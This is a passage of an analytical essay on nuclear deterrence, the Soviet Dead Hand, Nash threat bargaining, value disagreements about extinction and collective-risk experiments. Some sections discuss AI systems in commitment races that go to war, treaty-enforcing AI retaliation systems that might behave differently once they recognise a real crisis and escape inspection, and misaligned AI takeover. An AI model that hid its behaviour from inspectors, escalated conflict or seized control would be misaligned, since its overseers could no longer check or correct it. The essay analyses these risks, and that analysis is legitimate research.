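In a crisis, the general staff would send a radio station near Moscow part of the code needed to unlock the missiles. The station could then act without further orders. If its instruments detected nuclear explosions nearby and a break in communications with the general staff, it would transmit a launch order to communications rockets as far as 600 miles away. Those rockets would launch automatically, fly over the country's missile fields and send orders directly to the nuclear missiles, leaving the crews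 at the missile sites no part in the decision.

Accounts differ on how much anyone else would decide. Blair mentions a small team at the radio station that would carry out mechanical procedures. Nicholas Thompson, a journalist interviewed by KPBS (2009), says that a junior official in a bunker would receive the power to launch. Engadget's *Hitting the Books* compares this official to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. The official would be many ranks below Petrov and would have to decide whether to launch.

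Former Soviet officials disagree as well. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, published a study that a Pentagon contractor prepared in 1995. In it, the Soviet general Danilevich says the country explored a trigger based on sensors alone but stopped because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several others say the Soviet Union did deploy an automatic trigger but would have activated it only in a crisis.

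In September 2026, three news organisations published investigations of Kosvinsky Kamen, a command bunker in the Urals that is part of Perimeter, the system often called the Dead Hand. Other outlets announced that the Dead Hand was back. Podvig (2026), a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, replies in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that it never went away. Russia has recently completed a major upgrade of the bunker, but Podvig sees no sign that the basic principles of command have changed.

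Khodorkovsky (2026) reports in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* that, according to one of Perimeter's developers, modernisation has enabled the system to retaliate without a final human decision once someone has activated it in the relevant mode. This is one person's account of a secret system, relayed by a prominent opponent of the Russian government. If the officials who described an automatic trigger in the 1990s were right, the capability may not be new.

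### Why keep a deterrent secret?

In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but doesn't announce it in time to deter an attack. The real Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years. George Shultz, the American secretary of state when it became operational, didn't know about it. A secret system can't improve a country's bargaining position, because rivals don't take it into account.

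Thompson gives three explanations for why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. The government was so secretive that it didn't even tell its own arms negotiators. It may also have feared that the United States would find a way to disable or trick the system. Thompson also argues that Perimeter was mainly supposed to restrain Soviet leaders. If radar showed incoming missiles, they might have only ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate before they died. Because Perimeter would retaliate even if they were killed, they could wait to find out whether the warning was false.

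That last explanation best accounts for the secrecy, since a system can calm its owners without the enemy knowing about it. But secrecy still made Perimeter less useful as a deterrent, because an American leader who knew about it would have had less reason to think that killing the Soviet leadership could prevent retaliation.

The United States was more open about one of its own safeguards, an airborne command post that could order retaliation if Washington was destroyed. Blair adds that the US government gave some military commanders advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Delegating authority required less technology than Perimeter, but it meant that the president might not make the final decision.

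Russia now talks about Perimeter openly and uses it as a threat, whatever its original purpose. According to Adevărul, the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system existed and was on combat duty. In August 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded potential adversaries of it.

### Choosing a threat

Nash studied the choice of threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). His earlier theory took the no-agreement payoffs as given. In the 1953 model, each side first chooses what it will do if bargaining fails, and the two threats together determine those payoffs. The parties then divide the surplus according to the Nash solution.

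With 100 units to divide, A's share is still 50 + (dA − dB)/2. A therefore wants the threat that makes dA − dB as large as possible, while B wants the one that makes it as small as possible. A threat can be worthwhile for A even if carrying it out would hurt A, as long as it would hurt B more.

Suppose each side would get 40 without an agreement, so they split the 100 units equally. A then threatens an action that would reduce its own payoff by 10 and B's by 30. The no-agreement payoffs become 30 for A and 10 for B, and the split moves to 60/40 in A's favour. If B makes an equivalent threat, each side's no-agreement payoff falls by 10 from its own threat and by 30 from its rival's, which leaves it at zero.

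| | B makes no threat | B threatens |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes no threat** | Payoffs 40/40, split 50/50 | Payoffs 10/30, split 40/60 |
| **A threatens** | Payoffs 30/10, split 60/40 | Payoffs 0/0, split 50/50 |

Each side gets a larger share by threatening, whatever the other does. When both threaten, they return to an even split, but they now lose all 100 units instead of 20 if they fail to agree.

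This extra danger would do no harm if bargaining always succeeded. If it fails 10% of the time, each side gets 49 on average when neither makes a threat and 45 when both do. If only one side makes a threat, it gets 57 and its rival gets 37, so both still have a reason to threaten. Even if A's threat made talks more likely to fail, A would still get more than 49 when B made no threat, as long as the chance of failure stayed below about 37%.

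By the same arithmetic, the losing side in a war has the most to gain from a doomsday machine. Suppose a war is nearly over, and without a settlement the winning side would get 90 and the losing side 10. If the losing side can credibly threaten to destroy everything, both no-agreement payoffs fall to zero and the Nash split moves from 90/10 to 50/50. The winning side would gain nothing from making the same threat. Kahn similarly thought the superpowers would not build a Doomsday Machine, mainly because both were fairly satisfied with the status quo.

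### Carrying out a threat that has failed

Nash assumed that something would force the parties to carry out their threats, which he recognised they generally wouldn't want to do. In the example above, once talks have failed, A can get 40 by doing nothing or 30 by carrying out its threat. If B expects A to do nothing, the threat doesn't change the bargain.

The threat helps A even if B isn't certain that A would carry it out. If B thinks there is a 50% chance, the expected no-agreement payoffs are 35 and 25, and the split is 55/45, so A gains half as much as it would from a certain threat. This supports Szilard's view that a threat to kill everyone could work even if nobody knew whether its maker was serious.

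A government that wants a fully credible threat must intend to retaliate even though doing so would leave it worse off. Suppose its position is worth 100 if it stays at peace, 40 if it is attacked and doesn't retaliate, and 0 if it retaliates and the war continues. Without a threat of retaliation, the chance of attack is 30%, and the government can expect 82 on average. If it sincerely intends to retaliate, the chance of attack falls to 5% and the average rises to 95, so forming the intention is worthwhile. But if an attack comes anyway, retaliating reduces the value of the government's position from 40 to 0 and achieves nothing.

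In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that it could be right to intend to retaliate even though retaliating would be wrong. But a rational and morally good person who understood this couldn't form that intention, because they would know they wouldn't go through with it. To deter an attack, they might have to make themselves less rational or less good.

Kavka made the difficulty clearer in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. If you do, the money will be in your account before you're due to drink, and you're free to change your mind. You would happily drink the toxin for a million dollars, but by tomorrow afternoon drinking it won't gain you anything. Since you know this tonight, Kavka argued, you can't intend to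 drink it.

David Gauthier disagreed in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is also rational to retaliate when deterrence fails, even if doing so makes things worse. On this view, the government should judge the whole policy by its average of 95 and accept that it must retaliate in 5% of cases.

It's hard to accept that this gives a government a reason to kill millions of people after an attack. The policy was valuable because it might prevent the attack, and by then it no longer can. Gauthier later changed his mind. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he no longer thought it rational to carry out a failed threat, because doing so leaves someone worse off than if they had never made it. He distinguished this from keeping a costly promise, which may still leave someone better off than if they had never made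 it, because the promise secured the other person's help.

A government can avoid the philosophical problem by letting a machine retaliate. It then doesn't need to intend anything after the attack, because it has already given up the choice. But if Perimeter leaves the final decision to an officer in a bunker, the officer faces the same problem, and may well see no reason to kill millions of people on behalf of a government that no longer exists.

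### False alarms

A machine that will certainly retaliate after an attack might also go off by mistake. Kahn's computer could miscount explosions because of a coding error. Blair thought nobody could know how likely Perimeter was to launch missiles by accident, but that the risk clearly rose during a nuclear crisis. That is also when the Soviet leadership would be most likely to turn it on.

Thompson nevertheless believes that Perimeter made the world safer overall by giving leaders time to check a warning. Suppose that in a crisis with a false alarm, leaders would launch 10% of the time without Perimeter, but only 1% of the time if they had it and trusted it. Perimeter would then make the crisis safer as long as its own chance of launching by mistake was below roughly 9%. Nobody outside the Soviet command knows the real figures, so Thompson's view is plausible but unproven.

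A small annual chance of error adds up if a system has to run for a very long time. A machine with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm each year has about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm over a thousand years. To keep the total risk below 1% over a million years, the annual chance could be no more than about one in 100 million. An automatic system that enforced a division of the long-term future would have to be extremely reliable, or its mistakes would have to be survivable.

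In Schelling's theory of brinkmanship, a threat works because it carries some chance of accident. An enforcement system, by contrast, should retaliate after every real violation and never otherwise, so accidents only make it worse.

### Racing to commit

Kahn also imagined using a doomsday machine, which he called the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", to stop lesser provocations. The United States would publish a criminal code listing everything the Soviet Union must not do, and the machine would blow up the world if it detected a violation. The Soviet Union would rush to build its own machine and publish its own code first. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a doomsday machine.

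*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a similar danger for advanced AI. It concerns agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences, ignoring whether someone bullied them into the situation. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat whenever it expects resisting to turn out worse. It also has a reason to threaten others who haven't yet committed to resisting.

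Learning about a rival can be a disadvantage. An agent that discovers its rival has already committed will adapt to that commitment, so it may do better to commit before it learns anything about the rival. But an agent that commits early has had little time to think about what it is demanding.

Kokotajlo gives the example of two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies. One treats demanding more than the Nash solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Years later they meet, discover the difference and go to war.

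Two retaliation systems could conflict over a small difference in the terms they enforce. In Kıbrıs's example of the European Union and a risk-averse candidate country, the Nash solution is a tariff of about 0.33 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about 0.38. If the EU's system punishes any demand above 0.33 and the candidate's system punishes any offer below 0.38, no tariff will satisfy both.

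Kokotajlo doesn't claim that this is the likely outcome, and intelligent systems might foresee it. They could also adopt policies that remove the incentive to make threats, for example by refusing to reward them. But each system would still have to decide what counts as a threat, and the two systems in his example disagree about that.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, originally argued that a system could resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival's thinking. Its author then found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from leading to disaster.

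A compulsory delay might also help. Each side would announce its commitment, wait for a fixed period, and then decide, given what the others had announced, whether to make it binding. In the tariff example, the two systems would at least discover the gap while they could still close it. But they might compete over who could hold out until the delay ended, and the rule would be useless against a party that had already bound itself in secret.

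### AI systems that retaliate in proportion

In its 2026 essay on dividing future resources, Forethought suggests that the United States and China could each give AI systems the authority to retaliate if the other side broke their treaty. The systems would do so even when retaliation no longer made sense. Forethought compares this to the Dead Hand, but expects AI systems to be much less crude because they could answer a small violation with a small punishment.

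This would solve part of Kahn's problem. Suppose a violation would gain one side 2 units, and the other side's system would detect it 80% of the time. A punishment of more than 2.5 units would make cheating unprofitable. If the punishment is 3 units and the system has a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, an innocent side would lose an average of 0.03 units a year to false alarms. With a doomsday machine that had the same error rate, each side would lose an average of 0.5 units in the first year, assuming each holds 50.

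Proportionate retaliation could still set off a cycle of retaliation if each system treated the other's punishment as a new violation. Suppose a false alarm leads to 1 unit of punishment, and each system responds with 80% of the harm it has just suffered. The total damage comes to 5 units before the exchange dies out. At 100%, the exchange never ends, and at 120%, it grows until one side has lost everything. The treaty would therefore need a way to recognise legitimate punishment and correct mistakes.

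Like Forethought's plan to keep the two countries evenly matched, this works only if no single violation is decisive. A side that could seize everything would gain 50 units, so the punishment would have to exceed 62.5 units, and its rival might no longer be able to inflict it.

Forethought also suggests that each country could install systems able to damage it if it broke the treaty. The punishment would remain available even if the other country became too weak to retaliate. However, a country planning to break the treaty would have a strong incentive to disable its own system first.

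Both arrangements depend on verification. Forethought acknowledges that a country could design its system to detect and punish violations, but its rival might struggle to confirm that the system worked this way. Perimeter is a discouraging precedent. More than 40 years after the 1984 test, outsiders still disagree about whether a human must approve a launch, and former Soviet officials have given conflicting accounts.

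Treaty partners could agree to inspections, which the Soviet Union never allowed for Perimeter. Inspectors might examine an AI system's code and test how it responds to simulated violations. But the country could replace the system after the inspectors left, or the system might behave differently once it recognised a real crisis. Detailed inspections could also show a rival how to trick or disable the system, which is one reason Thompson gives for keeping Perimeter secret.

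The inspectors would also have to look for an off-switch. If a country's leaders can stop their system from retaliating, the rival may expect them to do so after a successful violation, which brings back the original credibility problem. If nobody can stop the system, a false alarm or badly written rule could cause damage that neither country wants. A switch that works only when both countries agree would let them correct a shared mistake without letting either back out alone. Each country would still have to convince the other that it had no hidden switch of its own.

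## Value systems that disagree on how bad extinction is

Groups with different moral views may disagree about whether human extinction would be worse than survival, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1962 that a nuclear war would be terrible. If groups disagree about extinction, the same danger can weaken one group's bargaining position and strengthen another's.

The total view, a theory in population ethics, holds that the value of a future is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives in it. If most future lives would be good, extinction would lose nearly all of that value, because almost all the people who could ever live don't exist yet. Suffering-focused views give priority to preventing suffering. The purest version, negative utilitarianism, counts only suffering, so it ranks an empty future above any future in which someone suffers.

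Milder suffering-focused views can reach the same conclusion. Suppose the future would contain ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering. Someone who weighs the two equally would value each set of eleven units at +9. Someone who gives suffering 20 times as much weight would value it at −10 and prefer an empty universe, even if both people agreed on every fact about the future. If there were 30 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, both would want humanity to survive.

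### Extinction and a future run by misaligned AI

Human extinction wouldn't necessarily leave the universe empty. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, points out in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) that an AI system that wiped out humanity would probably still colonise space to pursue its own goals. Some of the programs it ran might be able to suffer. A negative utilitarian could therefore see a pandemic that killed everyone as the end of most future suffering, and an AI takeover that killed everyone as the start of much more. (Tomasik guesses that if humans died out for some other reason, there would be about a 10% chance of another species evolving to colonise space.)

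It's also unclear whether misaligned AI would cause more suffering than AI under human control (Tomasik, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, 2014).

On the total view, a future run by misaligned AI is about as bad as extinction if nothing in it can feel. It's better than extinction if the AI systems have good lives, and far worse if they create suffering on a large scale. An AI system could also take control without killing everyone. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* stresses that an existential catastrophe, which destroys most of what the future could have been worth, doesn't require extinction. A permanent global dictatorship would also be an existential catastrophe.

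### How the disagreement changes the bargain

Suppose group A holds the total view and group B holds a suffering-focused view. If they race to control the future, there is a 50% chance of extinction. Otherwise each gets half of a future worth 100. An agreement would remove the extinction risk.

If extinction is worth 0 to both groups, each can expect 25 from racing. The surplus is 50, and the Nash solution gives each group 50. If extinction is instead worth 40 to B, B can expect 45 from racing (half of 50 plus half of 40). The surplus falls to 30, and B's share rises from 50 to 60.

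| Value of extinction to B | No-agreement payoffs (A/B) | Surplus | Nash split (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25/25 | 50 | 50/50 |
| 40 | 25/45 | 30 | 40/60 |
| 60 | 25/55 | 20 | 35/65 |
| 100 | 25/75 | 0 | 25/75 |

In the last row, B likes an empty universe as much as controlling the whole future, so the groups have nothing to bargain over. The only division both groups would accept gives A exactly what it expects from racing.

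If c is the chance of extinction and e is its value to B, the surplus is c(100 − e). As long as e is below 100, a higher c still widens the bargaining range, but by less as e rises. If e is above 100, no division of the future can satisfy both groups, and a higher c widens the gap between the terms they would accept.

This example assumes that B cares only about the size of its own share. Negative utilitarians would care at least as much about what other people did with theirs, which makes a different kind of deal possible. Tomasik (2011) argues in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that space colonisation would probably increase suffering even if human values guided it. But many people care deeply about humanity's spread into space, so he suggests that suffering reducers let them pursue it in exchange for stronger safeguards against future suffering.

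Suppose colonising space is worth 100 to A and −100 to B, because of the suffering it would cause, while extinction is worth 0 to both. If a race carries a 50% chance of extinction, A can expect 50 from it and B can expect −50. B would reject a treaty that only removed the risk of extinction, since colonisation would then be certain and B would get −100. Now suppose the treaty also included safeguards that prevented 90% of the suffering and reduced the value to A by only 5. It would be worth 95 to A and −10 to B, so compared with a race, A would gain 45 and B would gain 40. B would still prefer extinction, but A would not agree to that because it can expect 50 from a race.

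In this example, a greater danger of extinction makes B harder to satisfy. If the chance of extinction were 90%, B would expect −10 from a race and gain nothing from the same treaty. But if the danger were misaligned AI that would cause as much suffering as colonisation without safeguards, B would expect −100 from a race, whatever the odds, and gain 90 from the treaty. People who disagree completely about extinction may therefore still have good reason to cooperate on AI.

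### Would a catastrophe make compromise easier?

The prospect of a catastrophe can give rivals a reason to settle, but an actual catastrophe may leave them unable to. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay makes this argument about disasters short of extinction, such as most pandemics, nuclear wars and financial collapses. These disasters would make war more likely, and war would encourage countries to race for AI. Countries at war tend to develop technology quickly, take more risks to get it first and find it harder to cooperate. For example, the Manhattan Project grew out of the Second World War, and Pakistan began its nuclear weapons programme after its defeat by India in 1971.

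Tomasik thinks an AI race would probably leave everyone with less of what they want, including people who mainly want to reduce suffering. He suggests that the future could be 10%, 100% or even 1,000% worse if it began with a race rather than slow, cautious development. These figures are guesses, and their range shows how little anyone knows about the size of the effect.

A race would also affect whose values an AI system served. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Tomasik doubts that Americans in a cold war would want a powerful AI system to take Chinese values into account. Unpopular moral views would presumably fare no better. He thinks slower development would leave room to give people more of what they want and also reduce suffering, but he isn't sure countries will manage it. He quotes the arms control scholar Ted Greenwood, who found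 in 1986 that no agreement had stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and could build.

Tomasik considers the opposite possibility, that a common danger brings people together. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp began to cooperate when they faced problems neither could solve alone. Similarly, efforts to deal with climate change might build institutions that later help countries cooperate on AI. He calls this idea extremely speculative, and thinks wars usually lead to more wars, even though the Second World War also led to the United Nations. The boys faced problems they could still solve together, so the experiment is better evidence about the threat of a disaster than about its aftermath.

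In July 2015, Tomasik added a note to the 2013 essay saying he was less hopeful that reducing catastrophic risks was good from a purely negative utilitarian standpoint. Some dangers, such as malicious biotechnology, seemed to him too likely to cause extinction compared with their chance of causing only chaos and conflict. He no longer supported efforts to reduce extinction risks, except for those from AI. He made this exception because he thought most advanced AI systems would colonise space and spread suffering.

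As a rough example, suppose a disaster that people survived would increase future suffering by 20%, while extinction would prevent all of it. A negative utilitarian would then want to avert a danger only if it was more than five times as likely to cause a survivable disaster as extinction. In a 2008 survey that Tomasik cites, the median estimates were a 10% chance of nuclear wars killing more than a billion people and a 1% chance of them causing extinction, which makes survival about nine times as likely as extinction. For engineered pandemics, the estimates were 10% and 2%, so survival was only about four times as likely.

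Even so, Tomasik argues in the original essay that people should never support catastrophes, even if they conclude that one would improve the long-term future. Because so many others care about preventing these disasters, suffering reducers should look for approaches everyone can accept.

### Why caution can be expensive

In the tariff negotiation described earlier, the Nash solution fell from one half to one third when the candidate country became risk-averse. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, in general, when parties divide something without risk, a party does worse under Nash's rule if it is more risk-averse. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates this theorem and a similar one for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

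The candidate does worse because it is less willing to risk a breakdown. At a tariff of one half, the EU would accept up to about a 2% chance of breakdown to move the tariff by 0.01 in its favour, but the candidate would accept only about 1%. At one third, each would risk about 1.5%. Burgos, Grant and Kajii call this willingness to risk disagreement for a small gain "marginal boldness". In their model, as the chance of breakdown approaches zero, the parties settle where they are equally bold.

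Risk neutrality suits the total view, on which twice as many good lives are twice as good. The candidate's square-root utility is closer to the view of people who value each extra galaxy less than the last. Suppose A is risk-neutral, B has square-root utility, and extinction is worth 0 to both. In the earlier race, the Nash solution then gives A about 60 units and B about 40. Supporters of the total view therefore lose bargaining power because they consider extinction so bad, but gain some because they value each extra unit of resources as much as the last.

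Rausser and Simon show that the theorem is fragile, because aversion to breakdown matters far more than aversion to other gambles. One party can be more cautious than another about every gamble except those that might end in breakdown or something nearly as bad, and still be the tougher bargainer. A suffering-focused group could be such a party if it hated taking chances with people's welfare but didn't much mind extinction.

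The theorem also depends on how people think about risk. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, find it odd that attitudes to risk should affect a deal that involves none. Nash's model doesn't include the danger that talks will fail, which is the usual explanation for the effect. Volij and Winter use another theory, in which people give extra weight to some probabilities instead of caring less about each extra dollar. If both parties are risk-averse in this sense, becoming more risk-averse doesn't change Nash's division.

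The standard prediction has some experimental support. *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, 1988) reports three experiments whose results fitted the theory. However, the effect of risk aversion may have been smaller than that of focal points, which are obvious places to settle, such as an even split.

*Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that risk aversion can be an advantage in bargaining when a deal might leave a party worse off than no deal. A cautious party then has to get better terms to make the risk worth taking.

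Suppose groups A and B can each keep 20 units for certain by refusing to cooperate, or they can build an AI system together and divide 100 units, with a 40% chance that the project fails and leaves both with nothing. If both groups are risk-neutral, they split the 100 units equally. If B has square-root utility, it won't join for less than about 56, and the Nash solution gives it 61. If the project were certain to succeed, B's caution would instead reduce its share from 50 to about 47.

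Whether caution helps in a real negotiation therefore depends on whether the race or the deal is more dangerous. If the race could cause extinction, the cautious party needs a deal badly and can demand less. It can demand more if the race is fairly safe and the proposed deal is to build superintelligence together. Suffering-focused groups might often have that stronger position, because a joint plan to colonise space could be what they fear most.

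### Should a settlement reward indifference to extinction?

The best argument for giving B more is that it may otherwise choose to race. If extinction is worth 60 to B, it can expect 55 from the race, so it will reject an even split. A might find this outrageous, but it would still do better to accept 45 than to race and expect 25.

This argument justifies giving B 55, but not the 65 it gets from the Nash solution. If extinction is worth only 40 to B, B already prefers an even split to racing, so it doesn't need a larger share to stay. The additional 10 units in the Nash solution reward B for being less afraid, even though it would have signed without them.

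Supporters of the Nash solution could reply that B is not threatening anyone, since it sincerely thinks extinction would be less bad, and that a fair rule should take both groups' values into account. But A would then get a smaller share of the future because it cares more about avoiding extinction. That is hard to defend to anyone who doesn't already accept that bargaining strength should determine shares.

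The reward also encourages recklessness. If extinction is worth 40 units to B, raising the probability that a race causes extinction from 50% to 80% lowers A's no-agreement payoff from 25 to 10, but B's only from 45 to 42. The Nash solution then gives B 66 units instead of 60. B could improve its terms by sabotaging safety research, as long as that didn't make the talks too likely to fail.

B could also lie, since nobody can easily check how much a group minds extinction. If both groups really value extinction at 0, B can gain 10 units by persuading A that it values extinction at 40. If A makes the same claim, they return to an even split, but the apparent surplus falls from 50 units to 10. If both claim a value of 60, each will seem to expect 55 from racing. Those expectations add up to 110, so a deal that would benefit both looks impossible.

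Feigning indifference is not always the best strategy. The economist Martin Osborne studied a bargaining model in which neither side knows the other's attitude to risk. He found that a party may do better by seeming more risk-averse than it is, and that a party's greater risk aversion can even hurt its opponent. However, these results offer little protection to A if its rival can bluff convincingly.

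A simple compromise would split the future equally unless one group would do better by walking away, in which case that group would get just enough to stay. B would get 50 if extinction were worth 40 to it, and 55 if extinction were worth 60. Ray and Vohra (2024) use a related idea for bargains in which some parties could form a coalition and leave. In their solution, a coalition's threat rules out some agreements but isn't subtracted from the payoffs before the parties divide the gains.

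This compromise would weaken the incentive to lie but not remove it. If B falsely claimed to value extinction at 60, it would gain 5 units instead of 15 under the Nash solution. B would also gain nothing by making the race more dangerous if it valued extinction at less than 50.

### Bargaining rules that resist threats

A party can also discourage excessive demands by sometimes refusing them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has proposed refusing just often enough that the other side gains nothing by making them. Suppose A considers an even split fair and B demands 60. If extinction is worth 0 to B, A needs to refuse at least 29% of the time to keep B's average payoff from exceeding 50. If extinction is worth 40 to B, A has to refuse about two-thirds of the time, because B loses much less when talks fail. Each refusal leads to a race with a 50% chance of extinction, so in the second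 case the policy would carry about a 33% risk of extinction if B made the demand anyway, which makes it least attractive to the people who care most about survival.

Other proposals change the bargaining rule. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains that several standard solutions create the same incentive to make threats as Nash's 1953 model, because each side acts to maximise its own payoff minus its opponent's.

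The ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", is meant to reduce that incentive. With two parties, it is the average of two divisions. In each, a different party takes as much as it can while leaving the other just willing to cooperate.

Suppose extinction is worth 0 to B but −100 to A, which considers it much worse than getting no share of the future. With a 50% chance of extinction, A can expect −25 from a race and B can expect 25. The Nash solution gives A 25 units and B 75. Under ROSE, A could take at most 75, because B would refuse less than 25. B could take all 100, because A would rather have nothing than race. Averaging these two outcomes gives A 37.5 and B 62.5.

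If extinction were worth −200 to A, the Nash solution would give A nothing, but A's ROSE share would still be 37.5. Once A is willing to give up its whole share to avoid a race, making the race even worse for A doesn't help B.

Under ROSE, a party still gets more if it has a good alternative. If extinction is worth 0 to A and 40 to B, A could take at most 55 and B at most 75. Averaging those two outcomes gives A 40 and B 60, the same as under the Nash solution, so B could gain 10 units by pretending to value extinction at 40.

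Threats can still work under ROSE if they are conditional. B might improve its share by threatening a punishment that applied only if A refused B's terms, but not with a weapon that would hurt A whatever A did. B's gain would depend on how much it could get A to concede, not on how much suffering it could inflict, so ROSE still removes the incentive to make threats as cruel as possible. When the parties can't freely transfer payoffs, there may also be several ROSE outcomes, and they would have to bargain over which one to use.

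## Experiments in which a group that fails to cooperate may lose everything

In a laboratory, researchers can change the risk of a shared disaster and keep everything else the same. Nobody can do that with a real event, such as by rerunning the Cuban missile crisis with a smaller risk of nuclear war to see whether the two leaders would still have settled. Participants can lose only money, but the results show what people actually do when a common loss threatens them.

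### How large the danger has to be

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player made a non-refundable payment of €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left, and the money in the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the fund fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

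| Chance of losing all savings if the group fails | Average left if nobody pays | Left if everyone pays €20 and the group succeeds | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk is 90%, paying a fair share of the target is clearly better than letting the group fail. When it is 10%, the target isn't worth reaching, because the players would spend half their money to avoid a small chance of losing it. At 50%, both choices leave players with the same amount on average.

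For the group to succeed, a player should be willing to pay at most €40 multiplied by the risk, which is €36 at 90%, €20 at 50% and €4 at 10%. At 90%, six players can therefore divide the €120 in many ways that suit all of them. At 50%, only an equal division works, and at 10% they would be willing to pay only €24 in total.

Half the groups still failed when the risk of losing everything was 90%, although they had the most to gain from cooperating. No player can reach €120 alone, so contributing is a waste if nobody else does. Players can also take advantage of others. If five players pay €24 each, the sixth can pay nothing and keep €40.

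### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The players in that experiment knew exactly how much they had to raise. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied what happens when players are unsure how bad a disaster would be or what would trigger it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference to cooperation. This makes sense because a loss that is equally likely to be anything from €10 to €20 still averages €15, and players still know what they have to do to avoid it.

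Uncertainty about the trigger is much more harmful. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) measured how much a group can tolerate before cooperation breaks down. The experiment put 500 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. In one version the group needed exactly 150 chips. In the others, a computerised wheel picked the required number from a known range after everyone had paid.

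Suppose you are deciding whether to buy the last expensive chip needed to make the group completely safe. It costs €1 and earns you €0.05, so your net cost is €0.95. If the range is 10 chips wide, not buying the chip raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which costs you €1.50 on average, so you are better off buying it. If the range is 20 chips wide, not buying it raises the chance by only 5 points, which costs you €0.75 on average, so you are better off keeping your money. You break even when the range is 15/0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would collapse beyond that point.

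| Chips needed | Average loss a player avoids by buying the last chip | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None for certain; one reduced the risk by 7% | 18% |

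The prediction was very accurate for a theory of human behaviour, although players beyond the line still contributed more than the predicted zero. Each version had only ten groups, but the difference between the two narrowest versions and the other three is far too large to attribute to chance.

The gain from full cooperation barely changes across these versions. When the group needs exactly 150 chips, each player ends up €16.50 better off than if nobody contributed. The gain is €16 when the group needs somewhere between 140 and 160 chips, and €14 with the widest range. Cooperation still collapsed, because most of the benefit of each chip goes to other people. In the 140 to 160 version, the last chip costs its buyer €0.95 and is worth €7.20 to the other nine players together.

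Even a large surplus can therefore fail to produce restraint if each party thinks its own restraint hardly affects the danger. The point at which cooperation should collapse doesn't depend on the number of players, so two powers could have the same problem as ten. The problem could arise in AI development, where nobody knows at what point a system becomes dangerous. Binding promises or penalties would help by giving players another reason to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protected the ozone layer partly through trade restrictions.

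Knowing the threshold more precisely might also help. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, published in 2025, reviews the experiments, confirms the general pattern, and adds that an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold. The preprint of the same study, *Threshold uncertainty and early warning signals*, reports that large uncertainty undermined cooperation when that uncertainty was not later reduced. Barrett and Dannenberg calculate, however, that a warning that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would achieve very little. They also point out that real warnings may come too late or be false alarms.

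Players in these games know how likely each possible threshold is, but in reality people often don't. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies find that groups do worse when they don't know these odds, while others find no significant difference.

### Unequal players and promises

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, went back to the game with a known target of €120 and a 50% risk. A computer made the players' contributions in the first three of the ten rounds. In the equal version, it contributed €2 a round for each player, leaving each with €34 and another €14 to pay.

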